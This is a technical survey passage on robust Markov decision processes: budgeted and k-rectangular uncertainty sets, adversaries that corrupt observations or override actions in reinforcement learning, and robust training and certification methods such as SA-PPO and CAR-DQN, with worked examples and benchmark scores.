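### When nature chooses the states in advance

Mannor and colleagues prove that the non-adaptive problem is NP-hard, even if each $\mathcal{U}_s$ is a line segment. The problem is hard because a deviation in one state's transitions changes how often the agent visits the other states, and so how much damage deviations there would do. Nature therefore has to choose its $D$ states jointly, and with 100 states and $D=10$ there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ possible choices.

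If only the rewards can deviate, this interaction disappears, because nature cannot change how often a fixed policy is expected to visit each state. The loss from a state is the expected number of visits (discounted if the return is discounted) multiplied by the drop in reward, and nature picks the $D$ states with the largest losses. Mannor and colleagues show that the best policy can be found in polynomial time if a linear function can be minimised efficiently over each $\mathcal{U}_s$. Their method describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The return is linear in these frequencies, so linear programming applies. There is one constraint for every possible set of deviating states, which is too many to write down, but sorting the losses finds the constraint that a candidate policy violates most.

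The resulting policy may have to randomise, which is a serious restriction in some settings. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) point out in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* that a hospital can hardly choose treatments at random, and that a self-driving car that behaves differently in identical situations is hard to certify. They prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two stages and a single reward that may deviate.

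The proof starts from the known hard problem of dividing $3n$ whole numbers $b_1,\dots,b_{3n}$ with sum $nB$ into $n$ groups that each add up to $B$. In the corresponding MDP, the first step leads to state $s_i$ with probability $b_i/(nB)$. The agent then chooses one of $n$ final states, each with reward 1, and nature may reduce one of these rewards to 0. Nature picks the final state that the agent reaches most often, so the worst-case return is 1 minus the largest probability of any final state. This equals $1-1/n$ exactly when all $n$ final states are equally likely. A deterministic policy assigns each $s_i$, with its whole probability, to one final state, so to reach $1-1/n$ it has to solve the original number problem. A randomised policy avoids that problem by choosing among the final states with equal probability.

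A randomised policy can also outperform a deterministic one by an arbitrarily large factor. In the simplest example from Wu and colleagues, two actions lead to separate rewards of 1, and nature can cancel one of them. A deterministic policy gets 0, while a policy that picks an action by a fair coin flip gets one half on average.

For the two-stage problem with one deviation, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees nearly a fifth of the best deterministic policy's worst-case return. With more stages and more deviating rewards, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any constant fraction unless P = NP. Uncertain transitions make the problem harder still, because even with only two deviations it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case return above zero. Both hardness results concern policies that look only at the current state. Wu and colleagues show that a deterministic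 policy with memory can do better by an unbounded factor, but they leave open when one can compute such a policy efficiently.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The adaptive model avoids all of this. Mannor and colleagues treat it as a game in which the agent and nature take turns and both know how many deviations are left. The state of the game is the pair $(s,d)$, where $d$ is the remaining budget. For an episode of $T$ steps they solve it backwards:

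1. After the last step, set the value of every pair $(s,d)$ to 0. If the aim is to reach a goal, set it to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.
2. Go back one step. For every state, remaining budget and action, compute the value if nature keeps the nominal parameters, so that the budget stays at $d$.
3. If $d\ge1$, also compute the lowest value that nature can achieve with parameters from $\mathcal{U}_s$, using the successors' values at $d-1$.
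4. Give the action the lower of the two values, and let the agent choose the action with the highest value.
5. Repeat until the first step. The robust value is the value of the starting state with budget $D$.

As an equation,

$$V_t(s,d)=\max_a\min\big\{K_t(s,a,d),\ W_t(s,a,d)\big\},$$

where $K_t$ is the value if nature keeps the nominal transition probabilities $p^0$ and rewards $r^0$, and $W_t$ is the value if it spends a deviation:

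$$K_t(s,a,d)=\sum_{s'}p^0(s'|s,a)\big[r^0(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s',d)\big],$$

$$W_t(s,a,d)=\min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[r(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s',d-1)\big].$$

At $d=0$ only $K_t$ remains. For the route example, with deviations of up to 0.10, the procedure gives these success probabilities:

| Place | No deviation left | One left | Two left |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
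| B1 | 0.9216 | 0.8256 | 0.7396 |
| Best choice at A | Long, 0.9216 | Long, 0.8256 | Short, 0.80 |

At B1 with one deviation left, nature can use it there, which gives $0.86\times0.96$, or keep it for B2, which gives $0.96\times0.86$. The two products are equal here, but in general the minimum in the equation determines when nature deviates. With two deviations left, nature deviates at both places, and the value of the long route falls to 0.7396. A third deviation would change nothing, because neither route has more than two risky steps.

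The table also shows why the agent should keep track of the budget. Suppose the robot crosses other ground before it reaches A, and nature starts with two deviations. If nature has used one of them by then, the robot should take the long route, and otherwise the short one. The best policy is therefore not stationary in the original states, although Grand-Clément notes that the only memory it needs is the count of past deviations. Because nature sees the action before it responds, the policy doesn't need to randomise, and the sets $\mathcal{U}_s$ need not be convex.

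The running time is of the order of

$$T\,D\,|S|\,|A|\,(|S|+M),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $M$ is the cost of one minimisation over $\mathcal{U}_s$. Compared with an ordinary MDP, the budget multiplies the work by roughly the number of deviations allowed. A problem with 100 steps, about 20 states and 20 actions, one alternative per state and a budget of 11 needs some 20 million elementary operations, which takes a laptop well under a second.

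This efficiency depends on an assumption about what the agent can see. As Grand-Clément emphasises, the agent in an ordinary robust MDP observes states and its own actions, but here it must also know which transition probabilities nature used. A robot that falls on the ledge usually cannot tell whether it was unlucky at the nominal probability of 0.10 or whether the rock was wetter than the map showed. According to Mannor and colleagues, the assumption is reasonable when the deviation comes with a visible signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a stock market crash, or when it produces outcomes that almost never occur under the nominal parameters. The assumption is unnecessary for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the budget, because then only nature has to keep count of the deviations.

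#### Long-running systems and small deviations

When an episode has no fixed end and rewards are discounted, Mannor and colleagues offer two versions of the budget. The simpler one allows $D$ deviations in total and can be solved by enlarging the state in the same way. After those deviations, however, the environment behaves nominally forever, which is an implausible assumption for a factory that runs for years.

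In the other version, a deviation at step $t$ uses $\beta^{t-1}$ of the budget, with $\beta$ below 1, so later deviations use less. Relative to the amount a deviation uses at the current step, the unspent budget grows by a factor of $1/\beta$ per step. With $\beta=0.99$ and $D=5$, nature can keep deviating at roughly one step in twenty indefinitely. Because the remaining budget is now continuous, solving the model requires rounding it to a grid.

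Counting deviations also works poorly if the environment is always slightly off, because a hundred negligible errors would use up a hundred deviations. Mannor and colleagues therefore allow fractional deviations. Each uses a fraction of a unit of the budget, equal to the size of the change divided by the largest permitted change in the same direction. On the ledge, where the largest permitted drop is 0.10, a drop of 0.03 uses 0.3 of a unit. This approach requires $\mathcal{U}_s$ to contain every point between the nominal parameters and any other member. A grid over the remaining budget again gives an approximate solution.

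On the long route this freedom doesn't help nature. Splitting one unit evenly between B1 and B2 leaves the robot with $0.91^2=0.8281$, slightly more than the 0.8256 that remains if nature uses the whole unit at one of them.

### Choosing the budget

A budget of $D$ is only as good as the reason for believing that nature will stay within it. Mannor and colleagues derive one from the assumption that deviations at different steps are independent. If the probability of a deviation at step $t$ is $\alpha_t$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviations is at most

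$$\sum_t\alpha_t+\frac13\log\frac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\sum_t\alpha_t}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

The first term is the expected number of deviations, and the second is a safety margin. For the non-adaptive model, the sum runs over states instead of steps. For fractional deviations, $\alpha_t$ is the average amount of deviation at step $t$.

With 100 steps, a deviation probability of 0.05 at each, and a confidence of 95%, the expected number of deviations is 5 and $\log(1/0.05)$ is about 3.00. The square root is $\sqrt{1+90/3.00}\approx5.57$, so the margin is about $1.00\times6.57$ and the bound is about 11.6. The number of deviations must be an integer, so $D=11$ is enough.

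The bound is cautious. By an exact binomial calculation, the number of deviations would stay within $D=9$ with 97% probability and within $D=11$ with 99.6% probability. The margin matters less in longer episodes. The bound is more than twice the expected number of deviations for 100 steps, but for 10,000 steps at the same rate it is about 556, only 11% above the expected 500. Both bounds are far below the 100 and 10,000 deviations that a rectangular set would allow.

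The weakest assumption is that deviations occur independently. Suppose bad conditions instead arrive in spells of ten steps, and each of the ten spells in a 100-step episode is bad with probability 0.05. The expected number of deviations is still 5, but 8.6% of episodes have two or more bad spells, and therefore at least 20 deviations. Deviations then exceed a budget of 11 about twenty times as often as they would if they were independent. Storms and market crashes, the examples in which deviations are easy to observe, tend to last longer than one step.

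If the assumption holds, the confidence level also applies to the guarantee, as it does for an uncertainty set estimated from data. When the aim is to reach a goal, the overall success probability is therefore at least 0.95 times the robust value.

Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive model on a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop can hold 20 items, which it buys at 5 each and sells at 50. The number of customers on a normal day follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and the deviation is a rush of 20 customers in one day. Holding $n$ items costs $2n^2$ and turning away $n$ customers costs $7n^2$, so full shelves cost 800 a day and a rush when only ten items are in stock costs 700 in penalties. Rushes occurred at random, independently each day, and the team simulated 100,000 episodes for each of three rush probabilities.

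They compared policies computed for different budgets with the best policy for a model that includes the rushes. The policy whose budget was near the expected number of rushes did almost as well as that one. The nominal policy ($D=0$) and the fully pessimistic one ($D=100$) both did worse. The pessimistic policy keeps enough stock for a rush every day, which costs money even though most days have no rush.

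The experiment measured average profit under random rushes, so it supports a budget near the expected number of rushes rather than the larger one from the 95% bound. A designer who wants the guarantee has to accept a somewhat lower average profit. An ordinary day in the shop can also look like a rush. It has about a 0.35% chance of bringing in 20 or more customers, so roughly three in ten episodes contain at least one such day without any rush. Mannor and colleagues suggest counting these days as deviations and adding one or two to nature's budget.

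### Other limits that link nature's choices

The adaptive model can be solved backwards because the past affects nature's future options only through one number, the remaining budget. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016), in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, extended this approach to other uncertainty sets, in which nature's choices in some states can restrict the transition probabilities it may choose in states the agent has not yet visited. A set is $k$-rectangular if, for every group of unvisited states, nature's earlier choices can lead to at most $k$ different sets of remaining options.

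An $s$-rectangular set has $k=1$, because earlier choices never restrict later ones. A budget of $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$, one for each possible remaining budget. The definition also covers limits that don't involve counting. For example, the rock may be either dry throughout the episode or wet throughout, with a range of fall probabilities for each case. After any history, nature's choices so far are compatible with dry rock, wet rock or both, so $k$ is at most 3. Adding a label with these three values to the state is then enough. In general, the enlarged problem has at most $k$ times as many states as the original.

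The method soon needs much more computation as weather conditions are added. If the set is a union of $l$ rectangular sets, the history may be compatible with any of their $2^l-1$ combinations. Grand-Clément names two further limitations. The agent must observe nature's past choices, as in the budgeted model, and the theory covers only finite episodes in which no state occurs twice. It is unclear how to extend the theory to infinite horizons.

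Linking nature's choices without enlarging the state gains little, as Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They examine, among others, models in which all transition probabilities are mixtures of a few shared factors, such as a patient's genetic traits. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the ordinary robust Bellman equation evaluates policies correctly for these models. But the worst-case return is then the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains the model, so the links between states don't make the assessment any less pessimistic. A budget does make it less pessimistic, but requires a larger state.

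A more recent line of work returns to a nature that commits in advance, and limits the total size of its changes instead of their number. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, place a single bound $\beta$ on the $L_p$ distance between the whole transition table and the nominal one. They observe that nature's problem splits into two parts. It first divides the bound among the states and actions, giving each pair a radius $b_{sa}$ with $\|b\|_p\le\beta$. Once the radii are fixed, the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, and the worst case has a simple form: nature shifts the probabilities in the same direction $k$ everywhere, by an amount proportional to $b_{sa}$. For a policy $\pi$ with nominal return $J^\pi$, this gives a robust value of

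$$J^\pi-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v^\pi\rangle\,\langle d^\pi,b^\pi\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v^\pi_b\rangle}.$$

The angle brackets stand for sums over states. The first factor in the numerator is the value lost per unit of shift, computed from the nominal values $v^\pi$. The second is the sum of the radii, averaged over the policy's actions and weighted by the discounted number of visits $d^\pi$ to each state. The same radius therefore does more damage in a state the policy visits often. The denominator corrects for how the shifts change which states the policy visits. In it, $v^\pi_b$ is the value function the policy would have if the radii were the rewards.

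Kumar and colleagues show that the standard NP-hardness proof for non-rectangular sets does not apply to this one, because the proof needs many separate constraints. Their algorithms for evaluating a policy clearly outperformed brute-force search in experiments. The formula assumes that $\beta$ is small enough for every permitted table to contain valid probabilities. Taken literally, that excludes nominal models with impossible transitions, since nature could push a probability of zero below zero. The route example is such a model, because a robot at B2 can never return to A.

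## Adversaries that corrupt what the policy observes

An observation adversary gives the policy a false reading $\nu(s)$ of the state $s$, chosen from a permitted set $B(s)$. It does not change the environment, unlike the adversary in a robust MDP, which changes the transitions while the policy still receives the true state. Zhang and colleagues call an ordinary MDP with such a set for every state a state-adversarial MDP.

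In experiments a state is usually a list of numbers, such as joint angles or pixel brightnesses. $B(s)$ then contains every list in which each number is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, where $\epsilon$ is the attack size. This limit applies to each step separately.

### The adversary's side of the problem

Against a fixed policy, the adversary again faces an ordinary MDP, and its actions are the readings it may display. If it displays $\hat s$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

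$$\hat P(s,\hat s,s')=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,P(s,a,s'),$$

and the adversary earns whatever the agent earns, with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues attach a large penalty to every reading outside $B(s)$, so that the best solution never uses one.

The standard results for MDPs then apply to the adversary, so some deterministic rule that depends only on the current state does the most damage possible from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues consider only adversaries of this kind, and when the policy is stationary, this excludes no stronger adversary.

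### Why the best policy is harder to find

In an ordinary MDP, or a rectangular robust one, the designer can choose the action for each state separately. Here the adversary's choices are independent across states, but the agent's are linked, because $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$ determines what the agent does in every true state whose neighbourhood contains $\hat s$. Changing it may help in one of those states and do harm in another.

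Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example that has three states, S1, S2 and S3. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next state in the cycle S1, S2, S3, S1. It earns 1 for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$. The table gives the value of several policies under the strongest adversary.

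| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first policy is optimal without an adversary and earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary displays S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is anywhere else. The same kind of attack defeats every deterministic policy that stays when it observes one state and moves when it observes another. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move", which ignore the observation, and each does worse than tossing a coin between staying and moving from at least one state.

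No policy is best from every state either. To match "always stay" from S2, a policy must earn a reward at every step whatever the adversary displays, so it must choose to stay for all three readings. That policy has a value of 0 from S1, where a coin toss has a value of 50.

Zhang and colleagues use the coin toss as the randomised policy in their proof, but it isn't particularly good. Staying with probability 0.9 is better from all three states, and staying with probability about 0.9 is also the best any stationary policy can do from S1. A policy that responds differently to different readings only gives the adversary more options. There is a best stationary policy for any known starting state or distribution of starting states, but no single policy is best for all of them.

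In this example, an agent with memory can completely avoid the harm from corrupted readings. Its moves are deterministic, so if it knows it starts in S1, it can earn 100 by moving once, then staying forever and ignoring the readings.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, studied memory more generally. If the adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which each observation gives only partial information about the true state and the best policy usually depends on past observations and actions. They built a grid with a goal and several traps and let the adversary shift the reported position by one cell. The exact optimal policy, computed without a neural network, repeatedly led the agent into a trap. A solver for partially observable MDPs then found a policy with eight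 memory states that scored almost perfectly. However, that policy was computed against one particular adversary and may fail against another.

### How much value a policy can lose

Since the best policy is out of reach in general, Zhang and colleagues bound the damage to a given one. Let $D_{TV}$ be the total variation distance between two distributions over actions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Writing $\tilde V_\pi$ for the value under the strongest adversary, they prove

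$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|.$$

A policy that behaves almost identically throughout each neighbourhood therefore loses little. The coin toss behaves identically everywhere and loses nothing.

The bound is rarely tight enough to be useful. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. For the undisturbed optimum in the three-state example, the bound is 19,802 and the true loss is 100.

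Some tasks do justify the square in the denominator. Consider an agent that earns 1 for every right action and nothing from its first wrong action onwards. If false readings raise the probability of a wrong action from 0 to 0.0001 per step, the agent loses about 0.99, and the bound allows 1.98. For very small shifts in such a task, the bound is therefore only about twice the actual loss. It is looser elsewhere because it assumes that every task is like this one, and that every state the policy visits has a neighbourhood as bad as the worst one.

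Zhang and colleagues use the bound mainly to guide training. They penalise the largest change in the policy's behaviour within each neighbourhood, summed over the states met in training. They add this penalty to several standard algorithms, including PPO, which improves a policy in small steps, and DQN, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action and picks the action with the highest value. The robust versions are called SA-PPO and SA-DQN.

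On a simulated humanoid with $\epsilon=0.075$, plain PPO scored 5,271 without attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. SA-PPO scored 6,624 and 6,074 in the same two conditions. Training on attacked observations, the more obvious remedy, failed badly. PPO trained with attacks on half its steps scored 234 even without attack.

### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

SA-PPO's higher score without attack is awkward for anyone who thinks robustness has to cost performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that in most tasks the two goals coincide. They shrink each neighbourhood to the readings that share the true state's optimal actions,

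$$B^*(s)=\big\{\hat s\in B(s):A^*(\hat s)=A^*(s)\big\},$$

where $A^*(s)$ is the set of actions with the highest value $Q^*(s,a)$, and $Q^*$ assumes optimal play without an adversary. They call the result an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, and prove that in it the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust policy, from every state.

The theorem holds because any reading the adversary may display leads the optimal policy to an action that is also optimal in the true state, so the policy loses nothing. No other policy can do better, because any policy under attack is equivalent to some policy in the undisturbed MDP. The theorem does not cover the three-state example because the adversary there can swap states with different optimal actions.

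The answer therefore depends on how often a real neighbourhood $B(s)$ contains a state with a different optimal action. Li and colleagues prove that any state $s$ with such a neighbourhood lies within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps in a way that changes the best action. They conclude that for complex tasks these states $s$ take up a volume of about $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $d=10$, that would be one part in ten billion.

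This estimate is unsound. Li and colleagues prove it only for a continuous $Q^*$ with finitely many ties, and remark that in complex tasks one can treat the set of ties as empty. But if $Q^*$ is continuous, the best action can change from braking to accelerating only at states where the two tie. In two dimensions these states normally form a curve, and in three a surface. Finitely many points cannot separate two regions, because a path can go round them. So in a box-shaped state space with two or more dimensions, finitely many ties would mean that the same action is best everywhere else, and the agent would not need to observe anything.

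If the states where the best actions tie form a surface, the exceptional states form a layer about $2\epsilon$ thick, so their volume shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, not $\epsilon^d$. Exceptional states can be more common when the state has many dimensions. Suppose a state has 111 independent, normally distributed readings, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack size is 0.15. (These are the dimension and attack size of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.) If the best action depends on the sign of a single reading, 12% of states are exceptional. If it depends on the sign of the sum of all 111, the adversary can shift that sum by 16.65, which is more than its standard deviation of 10.5, and 89% of states are exceptional.

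A better argument for much the same conclusion is that two actions are almost equally good near a tie, so choosing the wrong one loses little value. If no action's value changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, an action that is optimal at the displayed state is at most $2L\epsilon$ worse than the best action at the true state. The exact optimal policy therefore loses at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over a whole episode, so in smooth tasks it is nearly robust even if exceptional states are common.

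The argument is weak where a small difference in position matters a great deal, as on a ledge or in the grid with traps. The theory of Li and colleagues is also limited to a finite list of actions. A robot that can apply any torque normally has a slightly different best torque in every state, so requiring the best action to stay exactly the same would exclude almost every false reading.

#### Pixel noise and changed meaning

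Li and colleagues have more direct evidence for video games. In their attacked frames from three Atari games, the ball or the cars are plainly still where they were, so the right action is unchanged. An adversary that can alter each pixel only slightly cannot move the ball, so it can only exploit the network's failure to locate it.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, agree with this observation but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that current defences look strong because the attacks used to test them can barely change what an image means. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce realistic frames that fit what the agent has recently seen but lead it to a bad action. In a driving simulator, one version of the attack erases the pedestrians from a crossing, and another makes it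 look as though the car has already crossed.

These attacks cut the reward by more than half in various environments, against every defence tested. They do not contradict the theorem, since the false frames lie outside the small neighbourhoods it covers, but they do limit its relevance. It is reasonable to assume that the optimal action survives faulty pixels, but not that it survives an intruder who controls the camera feed.

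### Largest error and average error

Ordinary training doesn't produce robust agents, which is surprising if the ordinary optimal policy is nearly robust in many tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. DQN reduces the average Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. That average can be small even when the error is large in narrow regions.

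Suppose the state is a position between 0 and 1, and the better of two actions is always worth 1 more than the other. A network overrates the worse action by 2 in fifty intervals, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.02 apart. It picks the wrong action in only 0.5% of states, and its average error for that action is 0.01. But every position is within about 0.01 of one of these intervals, so an adversary that can shift the observed position by up to $\epsilon=0.01$ can make the agent choose wrongly anywhere.

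A limit on the largest error rules this out. If every estimate is off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next, the network always picks the right action. Li and colleagues construct a task that makes both halves of the argument precise. For every measure of error short of the maximum, $Q$ can be arbitrarily accurate and still have an adversarial reading near every state. If the largest error is at most a small $\delta$, the vulnerable states take up only about $2\epsilon$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. The distance to $Q^*$ can't be measured directly during training, but by the contraction argument for the Bellman equation, the largest distance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest Bellman error.

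This proves that a low average error does not guarantee robustness, but experiments are needed to find out whether real networks have such spikes.

The largest error over all states cannot be computed, so the training method, CAR-DQN, approximates it. For each sampled transition, it looks for the nearby reading with the largest error, then gives more weight to samples with larger errors. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weighting, from counting only the worst sample ($\lambda=0$) to counting all samples equally ($\lambda=\infty$).

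Li and colleagues tested these settings on the game RoadRunner, attacking with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the pixels in small steps to make the agent's preferred action look worse. An agent trained on plain average error scored 0 under attack. CAR-DQN scored 48,230 with $\lambda=1$, 36,760 with equal weights and 24,540 with only the worst sample. Most of the improvement therefore comes from searching the neighbourhood of each sample. Emphasising the worst samples helps further, but using only the single worst one gives a lower score than equal weights, apparently because it wastes the rest of the data.

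### Scores on Atari games and simulated robots

The main Atari experiments trained CAR-DQN at an attack size of 1/255, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and tested it with PGD at up to five times that size. The scores are averages over 50 episodes for the version of CAR-DQN that computes bounds on the network's output over the whole neighbourhood.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, no attack | CAR-DQN, 1/255 | CAR-DQN, 3/255 | CAR-DQN, 5/255 |
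|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,332 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

Attacks of the size used in training barely affect CAR-DQN, as expected if the ordinary and robust optima coincide. At larger sizes, performance depends on the game, and the ranking of methods can change. On RoadRunner, an earlier method, RADIAL-DQN, scored slightly lower than CAR-DQN at 1/255 (45,990) but clearly higher at 3/255 (42,162) and 5/255 (23,248).

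Li and colleagues applied the same idea to PPO for robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. The table gives each agent's score without an attack and then under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Attack size | PPO | SA-PPO | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,622 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
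| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

The results for Walker2d and HalfCheetah are striking, but the Walker2d result depends heavily on $\lambda$. The score of 4,303 is the best from three settings of $\lambda$. The other two settings scored 1,098 and 1,362, not much better than the 1,064 of the strongest earlier method in the comparison. CAR-PPO will probably need tuning on each new task, with strong attacks to test each setting.

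In a follow-up, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, the same group showed a gap between theory and practice (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025). They trained agents directly for the max-min objective, always against the strongest adversary they could find. Scores without attack fell by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah. The worst score under attack was higher than plain PPO's in every case, but on HalfCheetah it was only 1,079, and that agent scored just 1,412 without attack.

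They explain that a shared optimum doesn't help if training never reaches it. They prove that max-min training by gradient steps approaches a policy that no small change improves, but which need not be the best one. They argue that the strongest adversary creates many more of these locally optimal policies, which are typically cautious and have low returns. Their remedy, BARPO, varies the adversary's strength during training, and it consistently did better than the direct method. CAR-PPO's scores also suggest that the drop comes from this way of training and is not an inevitable result of robustness.

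### What an attack can establish

Apart from sampling error, all these scores under attack are upper bounds on the robust value, since a stronger adversary might push them lower. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues lowered the scores by using a second neural network as the adversary. They could train it by reinforcement learning because the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. The network proposes a change to the reading, a simple rule trims the change to the permitted size, and the network's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training the network requires no access to the policy's internals, but it does require running the policy many times.

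On HalfCheetah, the strongest of five earlier attacks had cut plain PPO's reward from 7,117 to 489, nearly stopping the robot. The learned adversary cut it to −660 by making the robot run backwards. Policies trained for robustness also did worse against the learned adversary. On Ant, SA-PPO's reward was 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,511 under the learned one.

The same team then trained agent and adversary in alternation. This worked best for agents with memory, as the analysis of partially observable MDPs suggests. Memory without such training gave no protection (−886 on HalfCheetah). With the SA-PPO penalty added, the agents scored 6,157 on HalfCheetah without attack and 4,806 under the worst attack. On Ant, they scored 5,359 and 3,765. The Ant score under attack is higher than CAR-PPO's 3,099, but the comparison is rough because the 2025 tests included a newer learned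 attack, PA-AD, and because results vary so much between training runs. For example, SA-PPO scored 3,028 under attack on HalfCheetah in the 2021 experiments and 1,443 in those of 2025, at the same attack size.

A learned adversary can also fall short of the worst case, because the theory guarantees that an optimal adversary exists but not that a neural network will find it. On Hopper, CAR-PPO scored 2,430 under the learned attack of 2021 and 1,652 under an older attack that follows a fixed procedure. The learned adversary therefore missed at least one set of readings that does more damage, and nobody knows how many others exist.

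A guarantee requires a lower bound on reward that covers every permitted reading. For DQN agents, bounds on the network's output can sometimes prove that no reading within $\epsilon$ would change the chosen action. If that holds at every step of an episode, no attack of that size could have altered the episode. Zhang and colleagues certified every action, and therefore the score, for SA-DQN on Pong at 1/255. A single uncertified action removes the guarantee on the score, because the game may then continue from a state that the recorded episode never reached. They consider it impossible to certify reward this way for most tasks. Later methods certify reward by smoothing the policy with random noise, and small finite models allow exact checking.

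Agents can also rank differently on measured and certified robustness. On RoadRunner at 1/255, CAR-DQN scored 49,456 under attack and RADIAL-DQN scored 45,990, but Li and colleagues could certify only 76% of CAR-DQN's actions, compared with 99.4% of RADIAL-DQN's. The uncertified actions may be safe, since the bounds are conservative, but the only evidence for that so far is that particular attacks failed.

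## Adversaries that override actions

An action adversary changes the policy's actions but not its observations. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models of this. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The second model is for numerical actions, such as motor torques, and the adversary alters the action at every step by a bounded amount. If the policy chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$, the system executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$. They compare the first model to somebody suddenly pushing a robot, and the second to a constant force, as when the robot is heavier than expected.

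### Overrides with a fixed probability

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of executing $a$ in state $s$ when the adversary may interfere at all later steps:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

In the first model, the best robust value then satisfies

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b).$$

Suppose that in the route example an override at L makes the robot fall, while one at B1 or B2 moves it to L, from where it carries on. No override is possible at A. With $\alpha=0.1$, working backwards gives:

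- $V(L)=0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0=0.81$
- $V(B2)=0.9\times0.96+0.1\times0.81=0.945$
- $V(B1)=0.9\times0.96\times0.945+0.1\times0.81\approx0.897$

The short route keeps a success probability of 0.81 and the long one about 0.897, so the robot should take the long route. The short route was better, by 0.80 to 0.7396, against an adversary that could add 0.10 to the probability of a fall at every risky step. That adversary could turn any risky step into a fall, while an override at B1 or B2 only puts the robot on the ledge, from which it usually still reaches the goal. The long route also tolerates more frequent overrides, meeting the requirement of 0.7 until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.37, while the short one fails at about 0.22.

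### The equivalent robust MDP

The override model is a robust MDP with a particular uncertainty set. If the adversary draws its action from $\bar\pi(\cdot|s)$, an agent that intends $a$ faces the transition probabilities

$$\tilde P(s,a,s')=(1-\alpha)P(s,a,s')+\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(b|s)P(s,b,s').$$

Letting $\bar\pi$ range over all policies produces the uncertainty set. The expected reward shifts in the same way, because it depends on the executed action. The adversary can therefore choose a member of this set instead of choosing actions, without changing the agent's problem.

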